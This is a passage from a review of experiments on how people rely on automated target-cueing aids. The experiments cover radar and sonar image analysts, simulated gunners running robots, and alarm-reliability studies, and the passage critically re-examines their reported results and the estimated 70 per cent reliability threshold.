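For each marked object in the same experiment, participants could ask for the closest match in the program's library, that match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches in order. The list of three gave the best results when the program was accurate and the worst when it was not. Entin and Entin (1997) then used the single match with a confidence rating throughout. Accuracy was again higher with the program, but decisions took about 25 per cent longer, perhaps because people had to call up the extra information.

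De Maio and Becker (1994), in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, had Army aviators use a simulated infrared sensor to find vehicles and send a list of them to another unit. With software that detected and labelled the vehicles, they spent much less time exposed to the enemy, and their lists were no less accurate. The software detected either 60 or 90 per cent of the targets on a scan, and produced between 0.6 and about 20 false alarms.

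The design of the comparison with manual search favoured the software. De Maio and Becker matched the manual condition to the worst aided condition, so its landscape always contained 22 harmless objects, such as rocks, cows and wrecked vehicles. The other aided conditions had only one, five or six. Aviators searching manually therefore usually had more objects to examine and more chances to make a false report, so part of the time saved with the software may come from having fewer harmless objects in the landscape.

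People's opinions of cueing software depend on false alarms too. Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991), in *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, showed people infrared images marked by imaginary programs of varying quality, let them compare the marks with the true positions of the targets, and asked how valuable each program would be in combat. In the first experiment, only two of the 16 programs scored above 50 out of 100, and neither scored much above 60. Those two detected 70 and 90 per cent of targets, with no more than one false alarm per image. A second experiment lowered the false-alarm rate further, but the ratings did not improve. People gave these ratings just after seeing each program's mistakes, and the ratings may not match how they would use the program when nobody shows them the right answers.

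### Analysts who checked the marks

Few of these experiments used people who interpret such images for a living. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2008), in *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids*, recruited 25 people with a military background in reading radar images. They excluded five from the analysis for performing so badly that they clearly knew little about how targets look on radar.

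The other 20 analysts had to mark every tank, infantry fighting vehicle and armoured personnel carrier in 72 images, each with 10 to 18 vehicles. The remaining vehicles were trucks and bulldozers. Red ellipses imitating the output of recognition software surrounded 80 per cent of the targets, and 80 per cent of the ellipses were around targets. The analysts could take as long as they liked, and the experimenters told them to examine every vehicle, with or without an ellipse. Setter and colleagues mainly wanted to compare two on-screen magnifiers, but the choice of magnifier made no difference to accuracy.

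The analysts accepted 84 per cent of the cued targets and about 40 per cent of the false cues. Setter and colleagues concluded that the analysts had not simply followed the software. That is true, but checking the cues did not make them more accurate overall. Of every 100 vehicles marked with ellipses, 80 were targets. The analysts rejected about 12 of the 20 false cues, but also about 13 of the 80 correct ones. They were right about roughly 79 of the 100 vehicles, and would have been right about 80 if they had accepted every cue. Checking could still be worthwhile in practice if a strike on a bulldozer does more harm than a missed personnel carrier.

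Setter and colleagues did not report how many uncued targets the analysts found, but the figure follows from the others. The analysts found about 79 per cent of all targets, so

0.79 = 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × P(find | uncued target),

which gives about 0.59. Rounding in the published figures could move this by about 5 points either way. The analysts thus found 84 per cent of the cued targets and roughly 60 per cent of the uncued ones.

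Setter and colleagues placed the ellipses themselves, so the uncued targets may have been no harder to find than the cued ones. If so, the ellipses caused the gap. But the experiment had no condition without ellipses, so it is unclear whether they did any harm. Analysts working alone might have found 60 per cent of all targets, which would mean the ellipses only helped, or 84 per cent, which would mean they only hurt.

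In a second part of the study, nine analysts did a shorter version of the task while a camera tracked their eyes. They examined vehicles with ellipses more thoroughly than those without. They never looked at about 6 per cent of the vehicles, and they returned to some others, apparently because they lost track of where they had looked. Unless most of the skipped vehicles were uncued targets, the analysts must also have looked at some uncued targets and judged them harmless. Telling analysts to search more widely would not prevent those errors.

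### Advice before and after the decision

Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues ran experiments on over-reliance and under-reliance using photographs of Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001), 91 students looked at 226 slides, about half of which showed a soldier in camouflage. Each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second. Most students then saw the output of a "contrast detector", which was either the word "present" with a red circle or the word "absent" with a green one. The detector was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The students then gave their own answer and said how confident they were.

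Dzindolet and colleagues defined misuse as the student's probability of error when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the probability of error when the aid was right. Misuse was 0.27 and disuse was 0.13, and misuse was larger whichever aid the students had. Both figures come from the confidence ratings and are not percentages of wrong answers. A misuse of 0.27 means roughly that, among the slides the aid got wrong, a student would rank a random slide with a soldier below a random slide without one 27 per cent of the time.

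The difference shows that the aid influenced the students, but not that they relied on it too much. Anyone who gives any weight to advice, even someone who uses it perfectly, will make more errors when the advice is wrong. For example, an observer with a d′ of 2 might have an aid that is right 93 per cent of the time, as in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with coloured dots. With the best possible criteria, this observer would be wrong on about 61 per cent of the cases that the aid got wrong and about 1 per cent of those it got right. By the definitions of Dzindolet and colleagues, that is a great deal of misuse and almost no disuse.

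The quality of the aid made surprisingly little difference, since a student should follow a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time much more often than one that is right 60 per cent. However, the students learned how good their aid was only at the start, and Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) suggested in *A Framework of Automation Use* that feedback after every slide might have led them to use it differently.

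The same group then reported an apparently opposite result in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002). In three experiments, nearly 275 students tended to rely on themselves. According to the *Framework* report, students in the group's self-reliance experiments judged 200 of the Fort Sill slides and saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with each correct answer earning them cafeteria coupons worth 50 cents. Even among students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own answers.

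Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the difference to the order of events, reasoning that advice can replace a careful look only if it comes before the person has looked. The explanation is plausible, and it matters for target recognition, where the box is usually on the screen before the operator has examined anything. But the procedures also differed in what they measured. One recorded how far a verdict moved each answer, while the other recorded a single choice about payment. Students who thought the detector was better might still have chosen to be paid for their own work, and some wrote that it was fairer to earn a reward by their own performance. To test the effect of order alone, an experiment would have to show the verdict to one group before the decision and to another after it, let both groups give a final answer, and compare those answers.

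Before starting, the students also predicted that the detector would make about 14 errors in 200 slides and that another student would make about 46. Yet in the 2002 experiments they were more likely to neglect good advice from a machine than from a person. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed this to a "perfect automation" schema, the belief that machines hardly ever fail, which makes each failure stand out. An operator with this belief could accept cues too readily at first and dismiss them too readily after seeing a few mistakes.

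### Navy operators through a sleepless night

In the most recent of these experiments, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), active-duty military personnel searched sonar images of the seabed for objects that resembled real undersea threats. The analysis covers 36 participants, all formally trained in the task. They scrolled through long strips of seabed recorded on practice missions, into which the researchers had inserted five targets of the main type and five of other types. In most sessions, software drew dashed circles around likely targets of the main type, and participants accepted or rejected each one.

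Each participant completed four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep, at 7:00 a.m., 6:00 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7:00 a.m. the next morning. One of the first two sessions, chosen by rotation, had no cues. The software performed equally well in every session, but Smith and colleagues kept its performance level secret because the software imitated a system in service.

| | Rested, no cues | Rested, with cues | After midnight, with cues | Next morning, with cues |
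|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| False cues accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| Confidence when wrongly reporting a target (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | – | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Rested operators found as many targets without the cues as with them. They may have worked slightly faster without them, though the evidence on speed is weak. The cues could still have had a modest effect in either direction on the number of targets found, because a single target changes an operator's score for a session by 20 points.

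Tired operators with cues found as many targets as rested ones. Smith and colleagues did not attribute this to the cues, because nobody worked without cues at night and because operators in their earlier study had maintained their performance equally well through a sleepless night without cues. Fatigue affected judgement more. By the last session, operators were more confident in their false reports, while their confidence in correct ones had not changed. They also trusted the software less than they had the day before but accepted its cues about as often, so a questionnaire about trust would have been a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

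The operators accepted roughly one false cue in four, compared with two in five among Setter's radar analysts. These rates are an upper limit on the errors that the false cues caused, because an operator may report a target-like rock even without a circle around it. Smith and colleagues had the same strips of seabed with and without circles, so they could have compared reports of the same rocks, but they did not publish that comparison. They also did not separate cued from uncued targets when counting how many the operators found. Each strip had five main targets and the software marked most of them, so there would have been few uncued targets to count.

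Smith and colleagues found false-alarm rates of about 80 per cent both with and without cues. The seabed has no fixed number of non-targets, so they divided the false reports by the sum of false reports and correct rejections. A correct rejection meant correctly labelling a target of another type or, in sessions with cues, rejecting a false circle. Because the cues added a second kind of correct rejection, equal percentages need not mean equal numbers of false reports.

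### From still images to working analysts

Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, pointed out that many factors affect both analysts and algorithms, so a test has to isolate the differences due to assistance. They ran a demonstration to work out procedures for comparing image analysis with and without assistance. Much of the evidence on military images does not meet this standard, often because the studies lacked a suitable comparison, not because they had too few observers. See and colleagues had matched images but did not publish the matched scores, Setter and colleagues had no unaided condition, and De Maio and Becker gave the unaided aviators a busier landscape.

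Better tests are possible with working analysts. Klausmann, Peinspipp-Byma and colleagues recruited more than 40 military photo interpreters for an experiment with more than 100 real images (*Assessment of machine-assisted target detection*, 1999). Ewing, Redding and Kettler measured how target contrast and background clutter affect analysts in conditions close to their normal work (*Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context*, 2007). With measurements like these, an experimenter could check whether software misses the same targets that analysts miss when they work alone.

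Results from students and office staff probably carry over to professional analysts better for commission errors than for omission errors. Almost anyone who gives weight to advice will sometimes accept a false cue, but overlooking an uncued target depends more on how a person searches. In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues recorded the eye movements of professionals and novices viewing radar images and found striking differences in their search patterns. A novice who knows little about where vehicles are likely to be may have little except the software's boxes to guide the search, while an analyst who expects a launcher to park near a road has a reason to look there even if the software hasn't marked anything.

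An analyst also has more to work with than a single picture. In *Imagery Analyst Workstation User-Interface Analysis and User-Interface Requirements Document*, Malek, Brett and colleagues (1999) described how an analyst turns a question from intelligence staff into a list of things to look for, gathers reference images, studies the scene and writes a report. An older image may show that a boxed "launcher" has been in the same yard for months, exposing a false cue that nobody could reject from one picture. Comparing the images may also reveal a new shape under the trees where the software has drawn no box. People in the experiments had no older images, so their error rates could be too high for an analyst with time to consult them. The lack of older images matters less for a gunner with a few seconds and a single view, but the gunner also has to drive, talk or watch for other threats while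 the cues appear.

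## Simulations of gunners and drone operators doing several tasks

In the early 2000s the US Army planned a light armoured vehicle with a crew of three: a commander, a driver and a gunner. Its platoon would also have a robot vehicle, but no crew member whose main job was to run it. In a computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner had the fewest moments of overload and so seemed the best choice to run the robot. In some runs, however, the gunner stopped searching for targets in order to deal with the robot.

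Jessie Chen of the Army Research Laboratory and her co-workers then had students do both jobs at once in a simulator. They ran one experiment without cues, one with cues that were always right and one with cues that were often wrong. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance of Gunner's and Robotic Operator's Tasks* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reports the experiment with unreliable cues and summarises the other two.

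### Gunnery with a robot to run

Chen and Carla Joyner ran the experiment without cues in 2006. *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload When Gunnery And Robotic Control* (Joyner, 2006) gives detailed results for 20 students, evidently from the same study.

Each student faced two screens. The right-hand one showed the view from the vehicle as it followed a 4.3-kilometre route for about 15 minutes, past ten enemy and ten neutral targets. The student turned the sight with a joystick, fired at the enemies and reported the neutrals aloud. The left-hand screen was for the robot. About every 33 seconds, a synthetic voice also asked a question, such as which direction the enemy was from the robot.

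Without a robot, students found 13.6 of the 20 gunnery targets on average. They found 12.2 when they also had to watch a robot's video, 10.0 when they supervised a robot that drove itself and sent back pictures for checking, and 9.3 when they drove the robot by joystick. They also did worse with the robot when they had gunnery to do. Students supervising the self-driving robot found 68 per cent of its targets, compared with 80 per cent without gunnery.

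The self-driving robot had its own recognition software. It stopped at checkpoints to scan for targets, and a sound alerted the student when the software had found something. Students found 61 per cent of the targets at these stops but only 35 per cent of those along the route. When they drove the robot themselves, the figures were 68 and 52 per cent. Joyner suggested that students with the self-driving robot paid little attention to its video between stops and waited for the sound. If so, the targets they missed along the route were omission errors. But drivers have to watch the road anyway, which could also explain why they found more targets along the route.

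### Perfect cues and overlooked civilians

In 2007 Chen and Peter Terrence gave the gunner simulated target recognition software that made no mistakes. It cued the direction of hostile targets through eight small devices spaced around the student's waist, with a device vibrating on the side facing the target. Some students also had a visual cue on the screen. Vibration doesn't compete for visual attention, which the gunner already has to divide between two screens. When both cues were available, 65 per cent of students said they relied mainly on the vibration and 15 per cent on the visual cue.

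With the cues, students detected over 80 per cent of the hostile targets, more than they did without them. They also did better with the robot and on the spoken questions, and rated their workload lower. But they noticed fewer of the neutral people, whom the software never cued.

Chen and Terrence think the cues let students switch between the screens more efficiently. A student who trusts the cues can work on the robot until the buzz comes, turn to the gunnery screen, deal with the target and go back. That student spends less time watching the area around the vehicle and so sees fewer civilians.

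This comparison is the best evidence in the series that cues make people overlook what has no cue, because it includes gunners working without cues. The students could have missed civilians just by looking at the gunnery screen less often, even if they did not take the lack of a cue to mean "no civilians". In a real vehicle, a gunner could then respond correctly to a cue and fire without having noticed the people nearby.

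### Cues that were wrong four times in ten

For the experiment with unreliable cues, 24 students each did three 15-minute runs, one with each kind of robot task. Every run again had ten hostile and ten neutral people along the route. All the students had the vibration cue and a visual cue, a dot beside a small overhead diagram of the vehicle. Both cues showed the direction of a target to the nearest 45 degrees.

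Half the students had false-alarm-prone cues. In each run, the software cued all ten hostile targets, gave eight false cues and correctly withheld a cue twice. The other half had miss-prone cues, with the software cueing two hostile targets, missing the other eight, giving no false cues and correctly withholding a cue ten times. Each version was right on 12 of 20 occasions, which Chen and Terrence defined as 60 per cent reliability. A false-alarm-prone cue had a predictive value of 10 in 18, or 56 per cent, while a miss-prone cue was always right.

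| Robot task | Hostile found, false-alarm-prone | Hostile found, miss-prone | Neutral found, false-alarm-prone | Neutral found, miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the video | 78% | 61% | 33% | 58% |
| Supervising the robot | 55% | 53% | 44% | 47% |
| Driving the robot | 64% | 50% | 32% | 41% |
| Average | 66% | 55% | 36% | 49% |

On average, students with false-alarm-prone cues found more hostile people and fewer neutral ones. Chen and Terrence do not report a significant overall difference between the two kinds of cue on either measure. With 12 students in each group and standard deviations of 16 to 30 points, only a large difference would have been detectable.

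The difference is still in the direction one would expect from the perfect-cue experiment. A student who gets two cues in 15 minutes works almost unaided, and students with miss-prone cues found hostile and neutral people at fairly similar rates. Even if they found both cued targets every time, they must have found at least about 43 per cent of the eight uncued ones. Compared with this group, students with frequent cues scored about 11 points higher on hostile people and about 13 points lower on neutral ones.

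Adding the hostile and neutral people together makes the exchange clearer. The next table compares the totals with those from Joyner's students, who had no cues.

| Robot task | People and vehicles found without cues (of 20) | People found with false-alarm-prone cues (of 20) | People found with miss-prone cues (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the video | 12.2 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Supervising the robot | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
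| Driving the robot | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9.1 |

The comparison is rough because the students were different and Joyner's gunners also had to fire at some targets beyond their line of sight. But the totals are so close that the unreliable cues seem to have changed which people the gunner found much more than how many. That may be a good trade-off for a crew under fire, but it is a bad one on a street full of civilians.

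### The cost of a false direction

A box around a truck can lead an analyst to call the truck a launcher. The cues in this simulator were less precise, each covering 45 degrees of the horizon. A gunner who follows a false cue turns the sight, finds nothing hostile and turns back. Students received 18 cues in about 15 minutes, felt as a buzz about every 50 seconds, and nearly half led them to look where there was nothing hostile.

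A false direction leads to a commission error only if the gunner finds something in that sector and mistakes it for an enemy. This could have happened, because civilians stood along the route. Chen and Terrence measured how many targets students detected, how well they answered the questions and how heavy they found the workload, but they do not report how often students shot at neutral people. Joyner told students not to fire at neutrals, but does not report how often they did. The series therefore provides evidence about overlooked people and ignored cues, but not about whether false cues lead gunners to shoot civilians.

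The students with false-alarm-prone cues also missed about a third of the hostile people. The software had cued every one, so these misses were not omission errors in the sense used here. Some students may have felt the buzz but ignored it after too many false alarms. Others may have turned too late because they were busy with the robot, or looked in the right direction without spotting anyone.

### Who followed the cues

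Chen and Terrence suspected that the answer depended on the person. Before the runs, students filled in a questionnaire on attentional control, the ability to focus attention and to shift it at will. They rated how often statements such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another" applied to them. The researchers then divided them into high and low scorers. The shares of hostile people found, averaged from the group means in the report, were as follows:

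| Robot task | False-alarm-prone, low score (5 students) | False-alarm-prone, high score (7) | Miss-prone, low score (7) | Miss-prone, high score (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the video | 82% | 74% | 60% | 62% |
| Supervising the robot | 66% | 47% | 49% | 60% |
| Driving the robot | 72% | 59% | 40% | 64% |
| Average | 73% | 60% | 50% | 62% |

Students with low scores did much better with false-alarm-prone cues than with miss-prone ones. Students with high scores did about equally well with both in these averages. When the results were adjusted for spatial ability, they did slightly better with miss-prone cues.

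Chen and Terrence attribute the pattern to how much people depended on the software. Students who found it hard to juggle tasks followed the cues, which helped when every hostile person had a cue but hurt when eight in ten had none. Students who were confident they could juggle tasks relied on their own search. They found more people than the miss-prone software cued, but ignored many valid cues from the false-alarm-prone software. The results for miss-prone cues fit this account, since detection fell from 60 to 40 per cent among students with low scores as the robot task became harder, but stayed level among the others.

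The evidence for this explanation is weak. Chen and Terrence also divided the students by spatial ability, which left eight small groups. The difference is in the same direction at both levels of spatial ability and with both kinds of cue, but in each of those four comparisons one group has only one or two people. One student with a low score found every hostile person in all three runs, and one with a high score found 80 to 90 per cent with miss-prone cues. Without those two students, the contrast in the averages shrinks by about half.

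Chen and Terrence recorded which targets students found but not where they looked after each buzz, so they did not directly observe whether students followed or ignored the cues. They also had no runs without cues to show how well each student did unaided. The same interaction appeared in the robot task, where the gunner's cues gave no direct help. Chen and Terrence take this as a sign that suitable cues freed attention for the robot, but it could also mean that the students who had suitable cues happened to be more capable.

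The statistics are weaker still for neutral people. Chen and Terrence call the interaction significant at the 5 per cent level, but their reported value, F(1, 16) = 3.6, corresponds to a probability of about 8 per cent. A trust questionnaire showed no difference between students with high and low attentional control scores. An army would need a much larger experiment before using these scores to choose gunners or set their software's threshold.

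### Whether false alarms and misses do separate damage

Chen and Terrence hoped that differences between people might explain a disagreement in earlier research. In one account, which grew out of work by the psychologist Joachim Meyer, false alarms and misses affect an operator separately. False alarms reduce compliance, so the operator responds slowly to alerts or ignores them. Misses reduce reliance, so the operator keeps checking the raw information while the software is silent, which leaves less attention for other work. Responding this way would also be sensible, because if software never misses a target, the operator can trust its silence however many false alarms it gives.

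In an early study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people who flew a simulated drone, searched the ground and watched for system failures. People had no aid for detecting the failures, a perfect aid, or one that was 60 per cent reliable and produced either mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Wickens and colleagues described their results as consistent with false alarms and misses having separate effects. Yet frequent false alarms also drew people's gaze towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks, which hints at the opposite.

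Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) designed a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place on the upper part of a screen. They also had to press a key when a deliberately hard-to-read gauge below it left a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. After some practice, each student did 80 trials, and the gauge left its range in half of them. A voice announced these failures, with an accuracy that depended on the group.

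The proportions of hits, misses and false alarms were the same as in Chen and Terrence's gunnery experiment. Dixon and colleagues told students which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures announced | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alerts | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond, all failures | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
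| Seconds to respond after a correct alert | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| False alerts accepted | – | – | 35% | – |
| Unannounced failures missed | – | – | – | 5% |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. They accepted about a third of the false alerts. An unbiased observer with the unaided group's d′ of 3 would wrongly report a failure on only about 7 per cent of normal trials, so the false alerts probably caused most of these commission errors. The miss-prone aid did less harm. Students using it responded to its few alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid did, so the misses had not reduced their compliance.

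Students with the miss-prone aid also overlooked only 5 per cent of the unannounced failures. This is weak evidence about software that rarely misses targets, because these students knew their aid was miss-prone and so had good reason to keep watching the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues tested reliance by measuring how well students tracked the drifting target before any failure or alert. If false alarms affect only compliance, students with the false-alarm-prone aid should have ignored the gauge then and tracked as well as students with the perfect aid. They tracked much worse, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid and no more than 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the two unreliable aids was not significant. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, while misses damage only reliance.

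They offered three possible reasons. Frequent alerts may disrupt other work simply by grabbing attention. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so people may come to regard the whole system as unreliable. Finally, people may look at the gauge early so they can judge the next alert when it comes. Dixon and colleagues doubted this last reason because students with the false-alarm-prone aid took more time to decide, not less.

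However, early looking seems a serious alternative explanation to their conclusion. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Students who glanced at the gauge in the first few seconds may have been preparing for an alert that was almost certain to come and had a 44 per cent chance of being false. They would then have been acting on distrust of the alert rather than of the aid's silence. When this aid stayed silent, students agreed with it 92 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 93 per cent with the perfect aid. The claim that false alarms damaged reliance therefore depends on the tracking scores, which can't separate distrust of the silence from preparation for a doubtful alert.

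Dixon and colleagues cautioned that their results could not rule out a single process behind both effects. They had only eight students in each group and excluded one student from the miss-prone group for very poor tracking.

### Evidence that points the other way

In their two experiments with cockpit collision alerts, Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots performed better with a lower alert threshold, which causes more false alarms. The pilots were better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89) and made smaller errors in a tracking task that stood in for flying.

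Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain so large a gain. The 24 pilots were split between the experiments, so differences between the two groups may have contributed. Some of the gain may also have come from waiting, because pilots sometimes responded later with the lower threshold, and a conflict between two aircraft becomes easier to judge as they approach each other. A gunner facing a hidden soldier may not benefit from waiting.

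Wickens and Colcombe's alerts were also true more often than those of Dixon and colleagues, about 70 per cent of the time with the lower threshold compared with 56 per cent. Wickens and Colcombe warned against extending their result to systems in which most alerts are false. The two studies are compatible if operators can tolerate a moderate number of false alarms but lose patience with more.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task*, had 68 people monitor drones with an aid that warned of collisions. They made its false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Trust then fell by a similar amount with both kinds of error. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as the separate-effects account predicts.

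This supports the idea that false alarms damage general trust more than misses do in other experiments partly because they are easier to notice. But it does not refute Dixon and colleagues, whose students showed the same crossover. The students agreed with correct alerts more often when the aid was miss-prone (100 against 93 per cent) and with correct silence more often when it was false-alarm-prone (92 against 82 per cent). People can rely more on a false-alarm-prone aid than on a miss-prone one and still rely on it less than on a perfect one.

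The gunnery results are also inconclusive. Students with false-alarm-prone cues noticed fewer civilians, which suggests that they relied on the cues to alert them and otherwise looked at the robot's screen. If so, they should have found more targets with the robot than students with miss-prone cues did. They found more when they drove the robot (77 against 64 per cent of targets), but fewer when they supervised it (64 against 74 per cent), and the same share when they only watched its video. Chen and Terrence suggest that misses harm a competing task only when that task is hard enough, but this doesn't explain the reversal when students supervised the robot.

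The firmer finding for designers is that how operators respond when the software gives no cue depends on the kind of errors it has made. A crew used to software that often misses targets will probably keep searching, and its other work will suffer somewhat. If the software usually marks nearly everything, the crew has less reason to search and is more likely to miss a target the software cannot recognise.

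### Workload, training and stakes

A simulator can show how well the same cues work when the operator is busy. In the false-alarm-prone condition, the software cued all ten hostile people whatever the student was doing with the robot, but students still missed 22 per cent of them while watching the robot's video and 45 per cent while supervising it. Workload ratings rose from 61 for watching to 70 for supervising and 78 for driving. This loss in detection would not have appeared in a test of gunnery alone or in one that scored only the software.

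Trained crews might lose less performance than the students in the 2008 experiment, who had about two and a half hours of training. A gunner who has practised for months may be able to search and shoot without using all of his or her attention. Joyner named as limitations the use of students, a robot screen larger than a vehicle was likely to have, and a quiet laboratory without the noise and fatigue of real operations. Experienced crews also have time to learn where their own software fails, and the experiment's three 15-minute runs were too short for that.

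The students faced no real consequences for mistakes. A crew that may die if it misses an enemy could follow every cue immediately, whereas a crew worried about killing civilians or its own side could check each one for longer. The simulator results could therefore overstate or understate the rate of either kind of error.

The cues and the frequency of targets were also unrealistic. Few armies would accept software that misses eight targets in ten, and a real patrol may go for days without meeting as many hostile people as the simulation presented in a quarter of an hour, which was ten. Where targets are that rare, even a much better detector can produce mostly false cues, and a gunner who hardly ever finds anything may search differently. The 2008 experiment also tested only one level of reliability, 60 per cent, which is below the break-even point that reviewers have estimated at roughly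 70 per cent. No student in it worked without cues or with more reliable ones, so designers cannot use it to determine how good the cues would have to be to help the gunner.

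## How reliable a cue must be before it helps

Researchers have looked for the level of reliability at which cues start to help by varying reliability in steps or by pooling experiments that used different levels. The best-known estimate, about 70 per cent, comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, in which Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) pooled experiments where people worked with an alarm, a cue or some other aid that was sometimes wrong.

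### Where the 70 per cent comes from

According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Wickens and Dixon included an experiment if participants could see the same raw data as the aid, some participants worked without the aid, and the published details showed how often the aid was right. Participants also had to know, from training or instructions, that the aid made mistakes. Sixteen studies met these criteria and supplied 35 comparisons between aided and unaided work. Reliability was the share of all events on which the aid was right, including those on which it correctly stayed silent.

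Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because one level of reliability was significantly better or worse than another level that already differed from unaided work. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77. Schuler (2024) reports in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that reliability accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the scores.

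This scoring discards much information, because a large loss in a small experiment can score 0 while a trivial loss in a large one scores −1. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the size of each effect in standard deviations. They kept nine of the original studies, dropped the others mostly because they lacked a proper unaided comparison, and added three. The new line crossed zero at 65 per cent, with an interval from 39 to 72. That interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats 34 comparisons as independent although some studies supplied four or six of them.

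The crossing point also depends entirely on two studies by the same research group, which produced all nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid. Participants in both studies had a second task. In the 19 comparisons where the aided task was the only one, people always did better with the aid.

The aids in those single-task experiments were more reliable, averaging 84 per cent, against 68 per cent in the rest, so part of the upward slope reflects the difference between having one task and several. A line fitted only to the 15 comparisons with several tasks crosses zero at about 77 per cent, though ten of the 15 come from the two studies just mentioned. A requirement of 70 per cent may therefore be too low for a gunner who also has to watch a robot. For an analyst who only searches, these experiments show no reliability at which the aid did harm, but no single-task aid was less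 than 67 per cent reliable.

### Which answers count

Rein and colleagues also checked whether the benefit was related to the share of signals that the aid announced or to the predictive value of its alerts, and found no reliable relationship with either. Some entries from their collection illustrate this. Where a row has two effects, the experiment had two measures of performance or two display formats.

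| Task | Reliability | Signals announced | Predictive value | Second task | Effect of the aid (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 71% | 100% | 56% | No | +1.1 |
| Gauge monitoring and tracking | 60% | 100% | 56% | Yes | −2.2, −2.4 |
| Visual search | 75% | 75% | 23% | No | +1.0, +1.8 |
| Detecting rare signals | 95% | 40% | 40% | No | +0.4, +0.5 |
| Operating a drone | 80% | 89% | 89% | Yes | −0.3, 0.0 |

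The driving aid and the gauge aid, which Dixon and colleagues tested, both announced every signal, and 56 per cent of the alerts from each were true. Yet people did much better with the driving aid and much worse with the gauge aid. People also gained from the cues in the visual search experiment, although more than three in four were false. The aid that was 95 per cent reliable announced only 40 per cent of the signals. Only about one event in 20 was a signal, so an aid that never gave an alert would also have been right about 95 per cent of the time.

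A reliability figure depends on how many correct non-alerts the researcher counts. The aviation agency faced this problem when it wanted to know whether warnings from Conflict Probe were accurate enough for the main radar display. The software warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. When Rein and colleagues counted a large set of aircraft pairs that the software had correctly not flagged, its reliability was above 72 per cent, the top of their interval. When they counted none of those pairs, it was below 39 per cent, the bottom of the interval. A developer of target recognition software can likewise choose whether to count an unmarked tree as a correct answer.

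### Why people keep following poor cues

Operators can ignore an unreliable cue, so it makes their performance worse than having no cue only because they keep using it when they should stop. Wickens and Colcombe estimate that this begins when reliability falls to about 75 per cent.

One reason is that following the aid saves effort for other work. Schuler notes that people in the pooled experiments protected their second task when the aid was poor. In Schuler's own experiments, which combined threat detection with tracking, participants accepted less accurate detection so that they could attend more to tracking. An experimenter who scored only detection would call this over-reliance, but it may be sensible if the other task matters as much. A gunner may also judge it worthwhile to save attention for driving or the radio, although a missed target could be someone with an anti-tank weapon.

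People also get little feedback that would make them stop following the aid. Each correct alert rewards them for following it, but they don't find out about targets that both they and the aid missed. Operators in the sonar and radar experiments also never learned during the task which of their answers were wrong.

When people have only one task, a poor aid may have no effect. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time. The two better aids improved people's discrimination, but the 60 per cent aid did not.

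### Tanks in grassland

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, worked with the US Army's night-vision directorate and set out to measure directly how reliable the marks in a headset must be before they help soldiers. Participants looked at still, computer-generated scenes of grassland on an ordinary monitor and had to click on every tank. They had no time limit but were told to be quick as well as accurate. The software marked an object by placing a small picture of a tank above it.

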